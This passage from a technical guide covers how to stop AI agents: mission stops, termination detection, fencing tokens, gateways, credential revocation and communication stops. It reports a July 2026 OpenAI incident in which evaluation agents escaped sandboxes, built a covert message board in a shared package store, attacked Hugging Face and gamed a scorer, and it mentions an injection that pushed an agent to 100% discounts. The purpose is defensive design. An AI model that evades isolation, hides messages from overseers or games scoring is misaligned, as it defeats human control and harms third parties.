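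Khan put Temporal through the same four tests. It passed the test for repeated actions, even after Khan shut down the worker program during an approval wait and started a new one. It didn't prevent the other three failures. A parallel action went ahead during the wait, and a tool that had timed out still completed its action. After a cancellation, a tool stopped only if it regularly reported back to Temporal, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those reports.

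Temporal's documentation clearly explains how cancellations and timeouts work and never suggests that waiting on one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count these results as broken promises. But they mean Tarnside couldn't rely on Temporal alone to stop a mission. With SoundGate in front of the tools, the parallel action waited there too.

### Passing a stop down to sub-agents

In a mission with several layers of agents, a stop also has to pass from the top layer to the bottom. In some of the public reports that Khan collected, users describe cancellations that never reached the deepest active agent and a LangGraph sub-workflow that didn't stop when it received a cancellation.

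*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system of agents for scientific work in which pauses pass up from sub-agents to their parents and stops pass down. When a sub-agent needs an answer from a person, its parent pauses as well, and so on until the question reaches whoever is in charge. A stop immediately cuts off any text the models are producing, sets a kill flag on the top-level agent and every running sub-agent, and interrupts tools that are waiting on another program.

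The controller, the ordinary program that manages the mission, could read a list of two sub-agents just before Tarnside's invoice orchestrator starts a third, and the stop would miss the new one. The controller should therefore block new sub-agents and jobs for the whole mission before stopping the ones it finds. Mission labels also help. If every sub-agent and queued job automatically inherits the label "invoice payment", the credential service and the job queue can refuse all of them without a complete list.

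### When has a mission stopped?

A mission has stopped when no member is active, no message is in transit, and no effect is pending, all at the same time. An effect is pending if it could still happen without anyone doing anything more, such as a payment waiting in the 16:00 batch.

A controller that checks agents one at a time can wrongly report that they have all stopped. Suppose it checks the payment agent and finds it idle. The matching agent then sends the payment agent an invoice and finishes its own work. The controller checks the matching agent next, finds it idle too, and reports that everything has stopped just as the payment agent starts work on the new invoice.

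Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solved this problem for networks of computers that pass work to one another. Every message that hands over work must eventually get an acknowledgement. Each member of the network keeps two counts:

$$C = \text{messages received but not yet acknowledged}$$

$$D = \text{messages sent but not yet acknowledged}$$

A member may send an acknowledgement only if

$$C > 1 \quad \text{or} \quad (C = 1 \text{ and } D = 0).$$

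A member must hold back its last acknowledgement until it has no more work to hand out and has received an acknowledgement for everything it sent. That last acknowledgement goes to whichever member first gave it work. As a result, an unbroken chain of unacknowledged messages always connects the starting point to every member that is still involved. When the starting point has no acknowledgements outstanding, no such chain can exist, so the work is over.

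The controller can use this method at Tarnside. It started the invoice orchestrator, which gave work to two sub-agents, the matching agent and the payment agent. The payment agent has queued one supplier payment. At 15:40 a clerk stops the mission while a message from the matching agent is on its way to the payment agent. The table shows the number of acknowledgements ($D$) each is waiting for.

| Event | Controller | Orchestrator | Matching agent | Payment agent |
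|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk presses stop | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The message arrives; the payment agent's harness discards it and acknowledges it | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The matching agent ends; its harness acknowledges the orchestrator's message | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The orchestrator and the payment agent end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The queue deletes the payment and acknowledges it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The payment agent's harness acknowledges the orchestrator's message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
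| The orchestrator's harness acknowledges the controller's message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the fourth row, no agent is running and no work message is in transit. A check of the agents alone would report success, but the supplier payment would still go out at 16:00. The controller's count stays at 1 until the queue has deleted the payment.

Dijkstra and Scholten prove that once all the work has ended, the starting point detects this after a limited number of further steps, and that if its count has returned to zero, the work has ended. Both results assume that every member follows the rules and keeps responding. A crashed agent can't acknowledge anything, so at Tarnside the harness and the queue keep the counts, not the agents. If a harness crashes too, the controller may wait forever, which is inconvenient but safer than wrongly reporting that the work has ended.

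The method detects when work has ended but doesn't end it, so the controller blocks new work first. It was designed for messages, so Tarnside has to treat every tool call as a message. The payment gateway acknowledges a call only after it has confirmed whether the bank accepted the payment. A timeout doesn't count as an acknowledgement, since the payment may still go through.

Untracked work can continue after a mission is stopped. Joshi warns that a command can start while a model is still replying and keep running after the harness has discarded the reply, under an identifier the model never received. A mission stop therefore needs the same final check for leftover processes as a single-agent stop.

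### Refusing late work by mission number

Some late actions will get past these checks, for example because a thread was stuck when the controller ran them. The tools need a way to recognise and refuse late actions, even days later.

Distributed databases have a similar problem with locks, which let only one program at a time change a file. Kleppmann's *How to do distributed locking* (2016) describes a program that takes a lock, stalls until after the lock has expired, and then resumes and writes to the file. The usual solution is to issue every new lock with a higher number, called a fencing token. Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager* explains that the storage then rejects any request with an old number. The storage has to check because the stalled program still acts as if it holds the lock. A demonstration from etcd, a data store that computers use to coordinate their work, uses the same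 principle.

A mission can have a number too. Suppose Tarnside's invoice mission is running as number 7, and every credential, queued job and tool call carries that number. When the clerk stops the mission at 15:40, the controller raises the current number to 8 and sends it to the payment gateway, the mail gateway and the job queue. From then on, a tool accepts an action $a$ from this mission only if

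$$n_a = N \quad \text{and no active stop covers } a,$$

where $n_a$ is the number that the action carries and $N$ is the current one.

At 15:40:03 a leftover thread tries to send a payment with number 7, and the gateway rejects it. At 16:30 the clerk restarts the mission as number 8. A minute later another old thread resumes and tries to send a payment with number 7. The gateway rejects this one too, even though the mission is running again. If Tarnside had used only a "stopped" flag, the clerk would have cleared it at 16:30 and the old payment would have gone through.

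Stops differ from locks in how the new number reaches the tools. In Hazelcast's example for its locking software, the outside service gets the higher number from the next program that takes the lock. After a stop there may be no next program, so the controller has to send the new number to every tool itself. The stop isn't complete at a tool until that tool confirms it has the new number.

The number must also come from the credential service, not from the agent or the gateway. If the gateway stamped the current number on each call, a payment from an old thread would get number 8 and be accepted. The clean-up program also needs its own permission, under the new number, to delete jobs left over from mission 7.

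SoundGate provides the same protection by permanently refusing each cancelled run, a method Khan compares to fencing tokens. A mission number does this with one stored value per mission.

Neither method prevents a double payment if the stop came before anyone updated the books, because mission 8 would pay the invoice again with a valid number. SoundGate wouldn't catch the duplicate either, because it only checks within a single run. To prevent it, Tarnside's payment gateway also has to keep a list of paid invoices that carries over from one mission number to the next.

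## Stopping a tool: gateways and revoked credentials in two products

Stopping a mission doesn't help when several missions share a faulty tool, or when nobody knows which agent is at fault. Suppose Tarnside's customers start receiving e-mails that quote other people's orders. All three missions can send e-mail, so finding the source could take an hour, but blocking the e-mail tool for every agent takes a moment. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga says the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. A tool stop avoids that problem, but it also blocks the tool for agents that did nothing wrong.

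The two main ways to block a tool are to refuse calls at a gateway between the agents and the tool, or to withdraw the credentials that the tool accepts. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works mainly at a gateway, while Okta, which sells login and identity software, controls the credentials. Both companies sell these controls mainly for stopping a single agent, but they can also stop a tool. No independent test of either product seems to be public, so the evidence of how they work comes from the companies.

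### Refusing calls at a gateway

A typical gateway handles each call in four steps:

1. The agent's harness sends the call with a token, a temporary digital pass that identifies the agent.
2. The gateway checks the token's signature, which proves that a trusted service issued it.
3. The gateway compares the call with its list of stops. An entry can name an agent, a tool or both.
4. If an entry matches, the gateway returns an error. Otherwise it forwards the call to the tool.

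Because this happens on every call, a new stop takes effect on the next call. MintMCP's gateway has an off switch for a whole organization. The company says that when the switch is used, open sessions fail on their next request, with no grace period. PolicyLayer, another gateway vendor, acknowledges that a gateway can't stop calls it has already forwarded.

MuleSoft's product matches calls by the agent's identity. According to MuleSoft's setup guide, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, one policy flags suspicious behavior, such as a leak of personal data. A person reviews the flags and can "quarantine" the agent, after which a second policy refuses its requests. The control works only on gateways that customers run themselves. Customers must also set both policies to read the agent's identity from the same part of the token, or the second policy may not block the agent that the first one flagged.

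The guide applies these policies to model proxies, which are gateways between agents and the model. Quarantine therefore cuts the agent off from its model, but a tool call that its harness has already received may still run. Quarantine also doesn't stop other agents from using a faulty tool. To block the tool itself, Tarnside would need a different setting, such as the one listed in MuleSoft's *Inbound Policies Directory* that allows or blocks individual tools.

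MuleSoft has announced more ways to stop agents than its setup guide describes. When it announced general availability, MuleSoft claimed the four scopes that Axios reported, from a single request to a whole account, and said that a quarantine covers every model proxy at once. In an earlier post, it said that the product also revokes the agent's tokens and blocks its credentials. The guide covers only the stop for one agent, and only on proxies where the customer has already applied the policy. MuleSoft advises customers to practise a stop and a restart on a test agent. Tarnside should do this on every proxy, because a missing policy may go unnoticed until someone needs it.

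Gateways also depend on complete mediation, which means that every call to a tool must pass through the gateway. Stored keys can undermine this by letting an agent call the tool directly. Okta says that AI coding assistants often get access to company systems through keys and tokens kept in configuration files. If only the gateway holds a key that the tool accepts, a direct call fails.

### Withdrawing credentials

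Okta's *AI agents* describes how an agent that uses Okta can access tools without a permanent password for each one. The agent proves its identity with its own key and receives an intermediate token. It exchanges this for an access token at an authorization server, which issues tokens for a particular tool or group of tools. It then presents the access token to the tool.

To stop the agent, according to an Okta support article, an administrator has to disable three things by hand:

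1. The agent's record, so that the agent can't prove its identity to Okta.
2. The linked application, through which people sign in to the agent.
3. The associated authorization server, so that it issues no more access tokens.

The last step also cuts off any other agents that get their tokens from the same authorization server. Okta lets administrators stop a tool more selectively by deactivating one agent's connection to it. They can also deactivate a whole MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol.

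After the three steps, the agent can't get new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately. Nothing triggers the stop automatically. Okta tells customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for staff, so the speed of the stop depends on how quickly the staff on duty act.

Okta's marketing gives a different impression. Okta says in one announcement that it can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens, and on a product page it calls deactivation an "instant kill switch". These pages may describe different features or versions. But in September 2026 Okta was still planning a kill switch that revokes active tokens when an administrator deactivates an agent, according to SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance*. Customers are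 safer assuming that old tokens still work until they have tested this themselves.

Okta is also adding a gateway that decides whether to allow each action as the agent attempts it, as Anthony (2026) reports in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*. It makes sense to combine a gateway with credential revocation. The gateway acts immediately but misses calls that go around it. Revoking a credential also blocks those calls if they depend on it, though possibly after a delay.

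According to GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, even an agent that an operator has permanently revoked keeps its existing tokens until they expire. Elastic, a data search company, ends a revoked connection immediately, but the application can reconnect by asking for authorization again.

Revocation may also cover only one type of credential. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes an emergency control for OAuth, a common standard for granting access by token. The control leaves personal access tokens and agent tokens working. A full withdrawal has to block new tokens, cancel old ones and cover every type of credential the tool accepts, including API keys, which often have no expiry date. An expert in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* recommends giving each agent its own key and disabling it on the provider's platform.

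### Fifty more minutes of refunds

Suppose the refund agent receives a 60-minute token at 15:00 and Tarnside revokes it at 15:10. Many tokens carry a signature and an expiry time, so the payment tool can verify them without contacting the service that issued them. As Identity Authority's *Token Revocation* explains, such a token may remain usable until it expires unless the tool also checks for revocation. The agent can therefore keep using it for

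$$60 - 10 = 50 \text{ minutes}.$$

At six refunds a minute of up to £50 each, that allows 300 more refunds, worth up to £15,000.

Tarnside could shorten this period by issuing 5-minute tokens, which the agent would have to keep renewing. It could also require a live check, in which the payment tool checks with the credential service before every refund that the token is still valid.

| | 60-minute token | 5-minute token | Live check on every call |
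|---|---|---|---|
| Longest use after revocation | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | Only calls that have already passed the check |
| Most that could go out in refunds | £18,000 | £1,500 | The value of those calls |
| Requests to the credential service per hour | 1 | 12 | 360, plus token renewals |
| If the credential service goes down | Refunds continue until the token expires | Refunds continue for up to 5 minutes | Refunds stop at once, unless the tool skips the check |

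The extra traffic is trivial for one refund agent but could be substantial for a tool that receives thousands of calls a second. Each check also adds a short delay.

Availability may matter more. Suppose the payment tool and the credential service each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. With a live check, a refund needs both, so refunds are available

$$0.999 \times 0.999 \approx 99.8\%$$

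of the time. This roughly doubles the expected downtime, from 43 to 86 minutes in a 30-day month. With longer tokens, a brief outage matters only if a token needs renewing during it.

As a compromise, the payment tool could reuse the result of each check for 30 seconds. That would cut the checks to about 120 an hour and let through at most three refunds, worth up to £150, after a revocation. Tarnside could also use a live check for payments and 5-minute tokens for order lookups.

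### Blocking part of a tool

Blocking the whole payment tool would stop wrong payments, but it would also prevent the matching agent from looking up which invoices Tarnside has already paid. A gateway that recognizes individual operations can block payments and still allow lookups.

| Setting | What happens at the payment tool | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Block all use | Agents can't reach the tool | The tool may be leaking data or returning false records |
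| Block writes, allow reads | Agents can look up payments but not make or change them | Payments are going wrong, but the records are reliable |
| Block one operation | Refunds stop and supplier payments continue | Only refunds are affected |
| Require approval | Each refund waits for a person | Some refunds are wrong, and staff can tell which |

To block writes, the gateway must know which operations change data. Labelling each operation in advance and treating unlabelled ones as writes is more reliable than going by the type of web request. Semantic GPS's *Policy catalog*, which documents a hackathon prototype, includes a "write freeze" that blocks the four request types that normally change data. But some services also use one of these types for searches, and the Model Context Protocol uses that same type for every tool call it sends over the web, including reads.

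Blocking one operation is often simple under the Model Context Protocol, because a payment service can offer "send refund" and "look up payment" as separate tools. Some gateways can also limit how long a block lasts. For example, a stop in Fairvisor's *Kill Switches* can cover a single web address and end at a set time. A set end time is useful for planned maintenance, but after a fault it would unblock the tool even if nobody had repaired it. Fairvisor also has an override that skips the stops for a limited period, which breaks the rule that an active stop takes priority over everything else.

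The approval setting can be limited to amounts above a threshold. In Okta's example, a purchasing agent may approve invoices of up to $10,000 for a particular user, and that user's limit is checked at the moment of approval. A gate like SoundGate can hold the action until someone answers the approval request.

Limits like these can also make a bigger stop unnecessary. *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) quotes an example from Bhakti Pitre, who works on AI security at the software company ServiceNow. An agent that is allowed to offer discounts of up to 10% reads text containing hidden instructions and starts offering 100%. Pitre says this agent should be shut down, whereas one that merely stops producing results may need only a pause. A gateway that enforced the 10% limit would have refused the larger discounts. Staff would still need to investigate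 the agent, but with less money at risk.

### Stopping an effect instead of a product

An agent may respond to a blocked tool by trying to finish its task with another. Suppose Tarnside blocks the e-mail tool while the reply agent is answering a customer about a website bug. The agent receives an error, so it posts its answer on the bug report in the code tool, which automatically e-mails everyone following the report, including the customer. The agent may not be deliberately evading the stop, since the error showed only that the e-mail tool had failed.

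Tarnside should therefore be able to stop an effect, such as "send external e-mail", as well as a product. This requires a list, made in advance, of every operation that can cause the effect. For external e-mail, the list includes sending a message through the mail gateway and posting on a bug report that outsiders follow. When someone stops external e-mail, each enforcement point blocks the listed operations it controls. New operations count as able to send external e-mail until someone checks them.

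Stopping an effect can block more than people expect, and it is better to discover this before an emergency. For example, if the payment tool e-mails a receipt with every refund, stopping external e-mail would also stop refunds, unless Tarnside can turn off the receipts.

Stopping a product is still the better choice when only that product is faulty. If one payment service sends every payment order twice, staff may want to stop that service and pay urgent suppliers through another.

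The wording of the error message can also give a cooperative agent less reason to look for a substitute. MintMCP's gateway returns the message that calls "are currently disabled for this organization", which makes clear that the block is deliberate. Tarnside's error message could add that a person has stopped all external e-mail, whatever the route. The enforcement points should still block any substitute the agent tries.

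### When the gateway fails

A system fails closed if it refuses calls when the gateway crashes or can't reach its list of stops, and fails open if it allows them. Failing closed is the cautious default mentioned earlier, but the better choice depends on the tool.

There is a strong case for refusing payments, external e-mail and deletions while the gateway is down. If calls went through during an outage, every stop would in effect be lifted at once. A late refund annoys a customer, but Tarnside may never recover money it refunds by mistake.

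Allowing calls makes more sense when losing the tool would do more harm than misusing it. Looking up an order changes nothing, and without lookups Tarnside's support agents could answer few questions. The case is even stronger for a tool that warns staff of fraud. It is weaker for tools that read sensitive data, because nobody can undo a leak.

If the gateway has crashed completely, calls can get through only by another route, which agents might also use when the gateway is working. A backup gateway with its own copy of the list is safer.

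If the gateway is running but can't reach the list, it can keep using the last version it received. Cloudflare's *External Emergency Disconnect* describes a similar design, in which employees' devices regularly check a server to see whether they should disconnect from Cloudflare's network service. If a device gets no valid response, it stays connected or disconnected, as it was. With this design, existing stops would remain in force during an outage, but new ones wouldn't arrive.

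A time limit reduces that risk. For example, Tarnside's gateway could use the old list for one minute and then refuse payments and external e-mail while still allowing order lookups. If someone stopped refunds just after the connection failed, at most six more refunds would go out, worth up to £300.

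## Stopping communication: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A tool stop can cut every agent off from a faulty service, but the agents can still pass wrong data, passwords or plans to one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart did this on a large scale, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had discovered two weeks before the attack that agents were communicating, and had decided not to stop the evaluation.

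The two main accounts are OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organization that tests AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which they analyzed largely with AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, and they did not check OpenAI's report.

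### What the agents did and when OpenAI responded

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. But the sandboxes shared one internal service, a store of software packages that agents could install. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

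Agents had been using the package store as an improvised message board since May. The first note came from an agent that was missing a file during training, and it read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own. An internal team noticed some of this around May 26.

On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to port sweeps, in which a program probes a network for open connections. Responders traced them to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

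| Date (times in UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Probed the internal network and used the message board | Investigated the alert and let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package store, which went down | Found that agents had gained control of the store, took it offline and revoked their credentials |
| July 6–7 | | Brought a rebuilt store online at 01:16 on July 6 and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
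| July 8 | Reached the internet at 00:06 and started a new message board at 16:01 | |
| July 11–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | |
| July 19 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | Linked its agents to the attack, blocked all new ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 sections of the store used for messages and cut outgoing traffic |
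| July 23–29 | | Reported on July 23 that everything using the main model's family had shut down, then found and shut down one more version on July 29 |

Between July 8 and 13, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, about nine or ten a minute. About 700 of them joined the attack. They got past their network limits, ran code on parts of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded private data and code. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get passing scores on impossible tasks. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents, including this attack, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be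 breached, warns AI minister*.

OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert of July 19. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account, which OpenAI deleted early the next morning. A faster stop would have helped, but most of the delay came before the alert. The new message board had been running for 11 days before anyone began stopping the evaluation.

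### Which stop would have mattered

The first clear chance to stop the agents was June 27. OpenAI's report shows that heavy activity in the store continued after that date and caused the July 4 outage. Ending the evaluation on June 27 would probably have prevented the outage, but it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from runs that started after July 7 and used a different flaw in the store.

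The July 5 stop shows that timing alone would not have been enough. OpenAI took the whole store offline and withdrew the agents' credentials, which also closed the message board. Two days later the evaluations resumed with a rebuilt store, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages in it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or how significant it was, even though responders had found it on June 27. If, before restarting, they had required proof that agents could no longer leave each other messages, someone would at least have had to look for the channel.

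By July 9 the new message board was busy, but the attack on Hugging Face had not begun. Three stops were possible in principle. Nobody tried any of them that day, so the effects in the table are inferences from the two accounts.

| Stop on July 9 | Likely effect | What would have carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents on the board one by one | Ends the work of each agent that staff identify | Their messages and files, agents that had read them, and new agents |
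| Cut the shared channel | Ends coordination through the store | Each agent's own work, including any attack by an agent with internet access |
| End the whole evaluation | Ends every agent in it | The same models in other runs, and any data or programs the agents had left elsewhere |

Stopping agents one by one would have been slow, because more than 50 joined the main board within a few hours of its first message and OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. If the most influential agent had been stopped, another could have taken over. This agent, a coordinator, had itself succeeded the agent that started the board, and had received a file of that agent's research. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

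Cutting the channel would have removed something the agents depended on. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. On July 10, one agent posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users for the other agents to use. However, OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to a single agent, so cutting the channel alone might have made the attack smaller or slower without preventing it. Blocking the agents' internet access at the same time would have been much more effective, if the block had held.

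Ending the evaluation would have been the surest of the three. It would also have halted tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board, and interrupted the measurements OpenAI wanted. That seems a minor loss for a test. By July 11, though, the agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that collected its commands from a public dataset. Ending the evaluation would have stopped those agents from sending it new commands, but the program would have kept running, and only Hugging Face could remove it.

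OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its models more widely. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert only helps if someone acts on it, and the responders on June 27 already had an alert and had found the message board. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building tools to halt evaluations by task, type of agent or type of workload.

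### What a communication stop blocks and leaves open

A communication stop blocks messages between agents, writes to shared memory and files, and network traffic between the agents and the outside world. It does not block the stop signal, logging or the operators' access to the system.

The channel for the stop signal has to stay open because an agent may carry on with something harmful after its communication is cut off, and the operator would then need to halt it completely. Logging lets investigators see what the agents are doing and whether the block works. Operators need their own access to repair the fault and send corrections.

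Each of these open connections could become a channel between agents. Suppose Tarnside's agents can both write to a log and read it, perhaps to find out why an earlier task failed. During a communication stop, one agent could leave a note in the log for another to read. The agents should therefore be able to add to the log but not read it. They should be able to receive the stop signal but not send or change it. Operators should also have separate accounts. If Tarnside's staff and agents share a mail gateway, the stop must block only the agents' accounts.

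Tarnside also has to decide whether the stop should block the outside connections its agents need for ordinary work. If the stop blocked the model and the payment gateway, the agents could do almost nothing. Tarnside could exempt these two connections so that the agents can keep working on the information they already hold.

These exemptions need limits. For example, an agent could send a supplier a message by writing it in the payment reference. The payment gateway can prevent this by filling in the reference itself from the invoice number. If someone suspects the agents are making harmful payments, the company also needs a payment stop.

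### Why any shared resource can carry messages

OpenAI trains its models to send messages to each other through an official tool, but the agents in the incident used the package store. Switching off the official tool would therefore not have closed the board.

In general, agent $A$ can send information to agent $B$ if there is anything that $A$ can change and $B$ can observe. If $W(A)$ is the set of things $A$ can change and $R(B)$ is the set of things $B$ can observe, a direct channel exists whenever

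$$W(A) \cap R(B) \neq \varnothing.$$

Tarnside's ten agents form $10 \times 9 = 90$ pairs of sender and receiver. If all ten can read and write in one shared folder, switching off the message service leaves all 90 pairs able to communicate. Two agents that share no direct channel may also communicate through a third. If the refund agent can leave a note for the reply agent, and the reply agent can leave one for the patch agent, a message can travel from the refund agent to the patch agent.

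An agent can change more than the contents of files. On the July message board, agents put their messages in folder names, which required only the basic permissions they needed to install packages. Ordinary use of a shared service can also leave traces. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could see that others were fetching packages from the store even before any agent deliberately left a message.

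Messages can outlast the agents that wrote them. On July 19, agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. Blocking new messages would not have prevented this, so a communication stop also has to remove or hide suspicious material already in shared places.

One way to do all this is to give each agent its own copy of the shared files when the stop begins. The copy should date from before the trouble started, if that time is known. The agent can read the copy, but any changes it makes go into a space that no other agent can see. Staff can decide later which changes to keep. Shared databases need the same treatment, or at least a block on every field where an agent can enter free text.

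Tarnside should test the stop before relying on it. One test agent could try to leave a harmless code word everywhere it can write, including file names, comments, calendar entries and order notes, and a second could then search for it in everything it can read. A test that covered only file contents could have missed the folder names that OpenAI's agents used. Even a thorough test won't rule out every channel. For example, one agent might slow down a shared server in a pattern that another could recognize. Such signals usually carry far less information than a message board, but preventing some of them would require running the agents on separate computers.

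### The UK guidance of August 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorized. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will later replace it. In an earlier statement, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned that relying on detecting incidents after they happened would not be enough.

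The NCSC recommends that organizations deny agents network access by default wherever possible and use an allowlist to permit only the connections the agents need. If an allowlist isn't precise enough, a proxy that can interpret the type of traffic can hold anything outside the agreed limits until a person approves it.

The advice sets out four levels of network restriction. At the lowest, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, agents have unrestricted network access. At the highest, they have no outside connection and their model runs locally. For especially risky work, the NCSC considers the most robust choice to be an isolated, disconnected environment with all tools and information downloaded in advance.

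Downloading the necessary packages into each sandbox in advance would have helped in the OpenAI incident, because the agents would not have needed the shared store. An allowlist alone might have made little difference, since OpenAI's sandboxes already restricted network access and the store was an approved connection. Anyone writing an allowlist therefore has to check what each approved service can connect to and whether agents can use it to reach each other. OpenAI's new rules for high-risk work forbid both direct and indirect internet access.

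Even the highest level of network isolation doesn't by itself isolate agents from one another, because agents on a disconnected computer can still share a folder. The NCSC covers this risk separately, proposing a similar scale for isolating the computers themselves that ends with dedicated hardware kept apart from other work. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that a sandbox should control what an agent can communicate with locally as well as over a network.

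The NCSC says organizations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on agents immediately in an emergency. Turner reports that this may take more than ending the agent's process. Staff should also be able to restrict network access quickly and cut the connections between the agents and the servers that run their models.

Cutting the connection to the model goes further than a communication stop, because an agent that can't reach its model can't decide what to do next. Tarnside could do this without the provider's help by blocking the provider's address at its own firewall. That would cut off all ten agents at once, unless each used a separate connection. Running commands and queued payments would continue. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also advises keeping the agents, their supporting systems and the model servers separate where possible. This makes it easier to cut one connection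 and leave the rest working.

The NCSC also recommends that organizations make their agents' traffic easy for others to recognize, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. This could help outsiders trigger a stop. If the traffic that reached Hugging Face had carried such a label, its staff might have known to call OpenAI before July 16. The label would work only if the agents couldn't remove it, so a gateway should add it. Labeling would have been harder in this case because the agents used other companies' services as relays.

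The NCSC's advice is sensible, but the published accounts of it include no test results. The OpenAI incident supports the NCSC's warning that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. It also supports the advice to use several layers, since a second barrier that did not depend on the package store could have blocked the agents' internet access when the first failed.

### What an isolated agent should do next

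A communication stop has drawbacks even when it works perfectly. Agents that can't communicate may repeat each other's work, act on old information or miss a correction.

Some repetition is harmless. If two of Tarnside's agents look up the same order, the company pays for one unnecessary model call. Repetition is even desirable in a test like ExploitGym, because OpenAI wanted to know what each agent could do by itself. In ordinary work it can be expensive, and communication doesn't always prevent it. The agents on the July message board could all talk to one another, but the main coordinator still reported "too many duplicate efforts".

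A missed correction can do more damage. Suppose Tarnside starts a communication stop at 15:40. At 15:42 the matching agent notices that a supplier payment in the 16:00 batch is a duplicate, but the stop blocks its warning to the payment agent. If payments are exempt from the stop, the duplicate goes out at 16:00, and the stop has caused a loss of money even though every part of it worked as intended.

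Tarnside can avoid this by saving blocked messages and showing them to a person. A clerk who sees the warning at 15:42 has 18 minutes to cancel the payment. This is another reason to keep operator access open. But someone has to be watching, so Tarnside may have to pause all payments during a communication stop at night.

The company also needs a rule for what each agent may do while isolated. Waiting for other agents is not always safe, because an agent may treat silence as permission. On July 13, agents had prepared the next step of an attack on OpenAI's own package store and were waiting for a signal from other agents. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had adopted terms such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage their joint work. Nobody knows whether the agents would have kept waiting if someone had cut the message board at that moment, or gone ahead because no veto arrived. The operator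 should therefore block the effects the agents can cause at the same time as it blocks their messages.

For Tarnside's ordinary work, the rule could look like this:

| What the agent wants to do | During the communication stop |
|---|---|
| Look up data, draft a reply or test code | Continue, and save the results privately |
| Make a change that staff can easily reverse | Continue until its information reaches a set age |
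| Send a refund or payment | Continue only if a person approves it or the gateway can check current records |
| Do anything that needs another agent's answer | Wait; silence never counts as approval |
| Keep working past the time limit | Pause and hand the task to a person |

The gateways and the harness should enforce this rule, because an agent may misjudge how old or complete its information is. For example, the gateway's list of paid invoices can prevent a double payment even if the agents can't warn each other.

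The age limit depends on how quickly information changes. Suppose corrections that would affect a particular decision arrive at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that an isolated agent has missed at least one after $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-t/2}.$$

The chance is about 5% after six minutes and 22% after half an hour. A 5% chance might be acceptable for an order note that staff can correct, but it may be too high for a refund, where a mistake could be permanent, so the gateway should check the current record for every refund. The real rate will vary by task, so Tarnside would have to estimate it from its own logs.

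Tarnside must also decide what happens to blocked messages when the stop ends. If it delivers them all at once, agents may act on requests that are hours old. After an ordinary fault, each agent should first reload the current records. The harness can then deliver the messages, each marked with the time it was sent. If agents were spreading harmful instructions or stolen credentials, the company should keep the messages as evidence without delivering them, and restart the agents from clean records.

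## Stopping spending: trading limits and cloud budgets

Agents that can no longer exchange messages can still spend money. How well a spending stop works depends mostly on when the spending is counted. Stockbrokers in the US and the EU must check their limits before each order reaches the market, because a faulty program can buy billions of dollars of shares within minutes. Cloud providers often calculate costs hours after the customer incurs them. A company that runs agents pays cloud bills, but its risk is closer to a stockbroker's because its agents can act many times a minute with nobody watching.

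Agents can spend in three ways, and each needs its own stop.

| Kind of spending | Example at Tarnside | Where to stop it | What still costs money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
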